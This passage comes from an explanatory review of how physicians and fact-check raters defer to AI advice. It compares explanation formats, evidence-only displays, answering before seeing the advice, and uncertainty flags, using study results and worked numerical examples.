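The form of the explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. The table shows ranges because the researchers separated diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one.

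| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI (points) | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The lists did worst when the AI was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

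They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. The table only partly supports this, since radiologists followed wrong advice less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the lists, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis. Part of the benefit came from GPT-4's higher accuracy, which was 80 percent when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They note that this also removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

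Overall accuracy followed a similar pattern in radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience. The researchers did not report how often each group followed wrong diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether any format narrowed the gap. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) has the same limitation. Adding explanations to an AI's advice made dermatologists more accurate, and how much they improved was not correlated with their experience (correlation −0.08, 61 dermatologists). But these results combine right and wrong advice, so novices could still have been harmed more when the AI was wrong.

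### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also show the evaluator what it found and leave the conclusion to them. Jain and colleagues tested this with their fact-checker, which searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people, one of which worked unaided while the others saw different parts of the output. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

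Unaided raters were right on 71.3 percent of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5 percent of those it got wrong. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, scored 79.3 and 64.0 percent. The first gain is statistically significant and the second could be chance, so the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

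Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86 percent, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also hurt performance when the AI was wrong. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not remove the harm from adding the reasoning and verdict. Showing arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor hurt.

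A likely reason is that an AI can find the right source but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see only the quotation can still draw the right one. Jain and colleagues classed a case as AI-wrong whenever the final verdict was wrong, so the evidence in some of those cases may have been good.

None of the ten groups separated weaker from stronger raters, but the later rounds allow a rough comparison. On these sentences, evidence raised the less practised raters' overall accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, close to the 74.1 percent that more practised raters later reached alone. Evidence no longer gave the practised raters a significant benefit, so it may have nearly closed this gap in overall accuracy. But it helped mainly where the AI was right, so this is not evidence that weaker raters became better at rejecting wrong advice.

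### Answering before seeing the advice

Evaluators may defer less if they commit to an answer first. In Orson Xu's experiment, both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on three ways to slow people down: asking for their answer first, showing advice only on request, and making them wait for it. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

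This protection also makes the assistant's correct advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came afterwards.

Answering first protects only the correct answers an evaluator already has, which limits how much it can help weak evaluators. If nobody abandoned a correct answer, the invented novice's accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong would rise from 12 to 40 percent, and the expert's from 48 to 80 percent. Both would improve, but the gap would grow from 36 points to 40. If the novice also kept wrong answers, correct advice would no longer help, and the novice needs that help far more than the expert does.

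Pesapane's mammography experiment is one of the few that tested both orders at different levels of experience. The gap between the least and most experienced radiologists seemed about the same in either order, but the experiment had only two readers at each level and used different measures for the two orders, so it is weak evidence on whether order narrows the gap.

### Flagging uncertain answers

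Calibrated deference is easier if the assistant shows which of its answers are doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a signal on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating. The rating averaged judgments by three language models from different families.

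Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received both signals together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The 7.6-point difference is also an average across right and wrong recommendations and across all the physicians, so it doesn't show whether weaker physicians benefited more.

An example shows why they might not. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and flags 20 percent of its answers as uncertain. It is right on 60 percent of the flagged answers and 97.5 percent of the others. One evaluator is right 85 percent of the time and another 60 percent. Both answer the flagged questions themselves and accept the assistant's other answers. Their errors are independent of the assistant's.

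Out of 1,000 answers, the assistant gets 100 wrong. It flags 80 of these errors, along with 120 correct answers.

| | 85% evaluator | 60% evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's errors corrected | 68 | 48 |
| Assistant's correct answers spoiled | 18 | 48 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on AI-wrong cases | 68% | 48% |

Better calibration can widen the gap. Without flags, if neither evaluator can tell which of their own answers to trust, both should accept all of the assistant's answers, and neither would correct any errors. With flags, a gap opens of 20 points on the cases where the AI is wrong and five points overall. The weaker evaluator corrects 48 errors but introduces 48 new ones. An evaluator who is right less than 60 percent of the time should accept even the flagged answers, and would correct none of the assistant's errors.

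The result depends on what evaluators did before they had flags. A stronger evaluator who could already tell clear cases from unclear ones, like the expert in an earlier example, was right on 49 percent of AI-wrong cases without flags. Flags unrelated to which cases that evaluator finds clear raise this to about 78 percent. The weaker evaluator's figure rises from zero to 48 percent, so the gap shrinks from 49 points to 30. But the weaker evaluator loses as many correct answers on AI-right cases as they gain on AI-wrong ones, so this does not count as narrowing either.

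Jain and colleagues found a real case much like the invented one. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences. When several people voted on each of the 280 sentences it was least certain about, accuracy over the full set rose to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when the raters also saw the AI's evidence. The raters who saw the evidence had more practice, which may explain part of the improvement. In the final round, practised raters without evidence brought accuracy over the full set to 90.3 percent. The researchers also chose the cut-off for "uncertain" on the same sentences they used to measure the benefit, which probably overstates the benefit a little.

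### Confident errors

Flags catch a wrong answer only if the assistant gave it with low confidence. The evaluator accepts high-confidence answers without judging them, so their skill makes no difference to the errors among those answers. In the worked example, 20 of the 100 errors had no flag, so even a perfect evaluator could correct only 80.

In the next table, the assistant is always 90 percent accurate and flags 20 percent of its answers. Only the share of its errors that it flags varies.

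| Share of errors flagged | 85% evaluator, overall | 85% evaluator, AI-wrong cases | 60% evaluator, overall | 60% evaluator, AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 68% | 90% | 48% |
| 40% | 91% | 34% | 86% | 24% |
| 20% | 89% | 17% | 84% | 12% |

In the last row, flagged answers are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Both evaluators are less accurate when they judge only the flagged answers than they would be if they copied the assistant every time. The gap between them on cases where the assistant is wrong falls from 20 points to five, but only because neither evaluator judges most of the errors.

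Real systems make many confident errors. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their fact-checker made about 236 errors, only about 111 of them among the 280 least certain sentences. More than half of the errors were therefore outside the set that the raters judged, even though the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated. This can happen because, when an assistant gives most of its answers with high confidence, a small error rate among them can produce more errors than a large error rate among a few doubtful ones.

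The way developers measure confidence can also hide mistakes. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. This method detects inconsistent answers, but a model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time and so be rated as highly confident.

Asking other models, as Qazi and colleagues did, helps only if those models don't make the same mistake. Catching errors this way was probably easier in their trial than in ordinary use, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and the three models may well have been able to answer correctly. If all three made the same mistake, the traffic light could be green for a wrong answer. That would be worse than having no light, because it would give a doubtful physician a reason to stop checking.

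Such false reassurance can harm weaker evaluators most. An expert may notice that a confident answer contradicts something they know and overrule it, but a novice who relies on the flags to decide which answers to question has no other warning. Auditing a sample of the unflagged answers can estimate how often confident errors occur, but it corrects only the errors in that sample.
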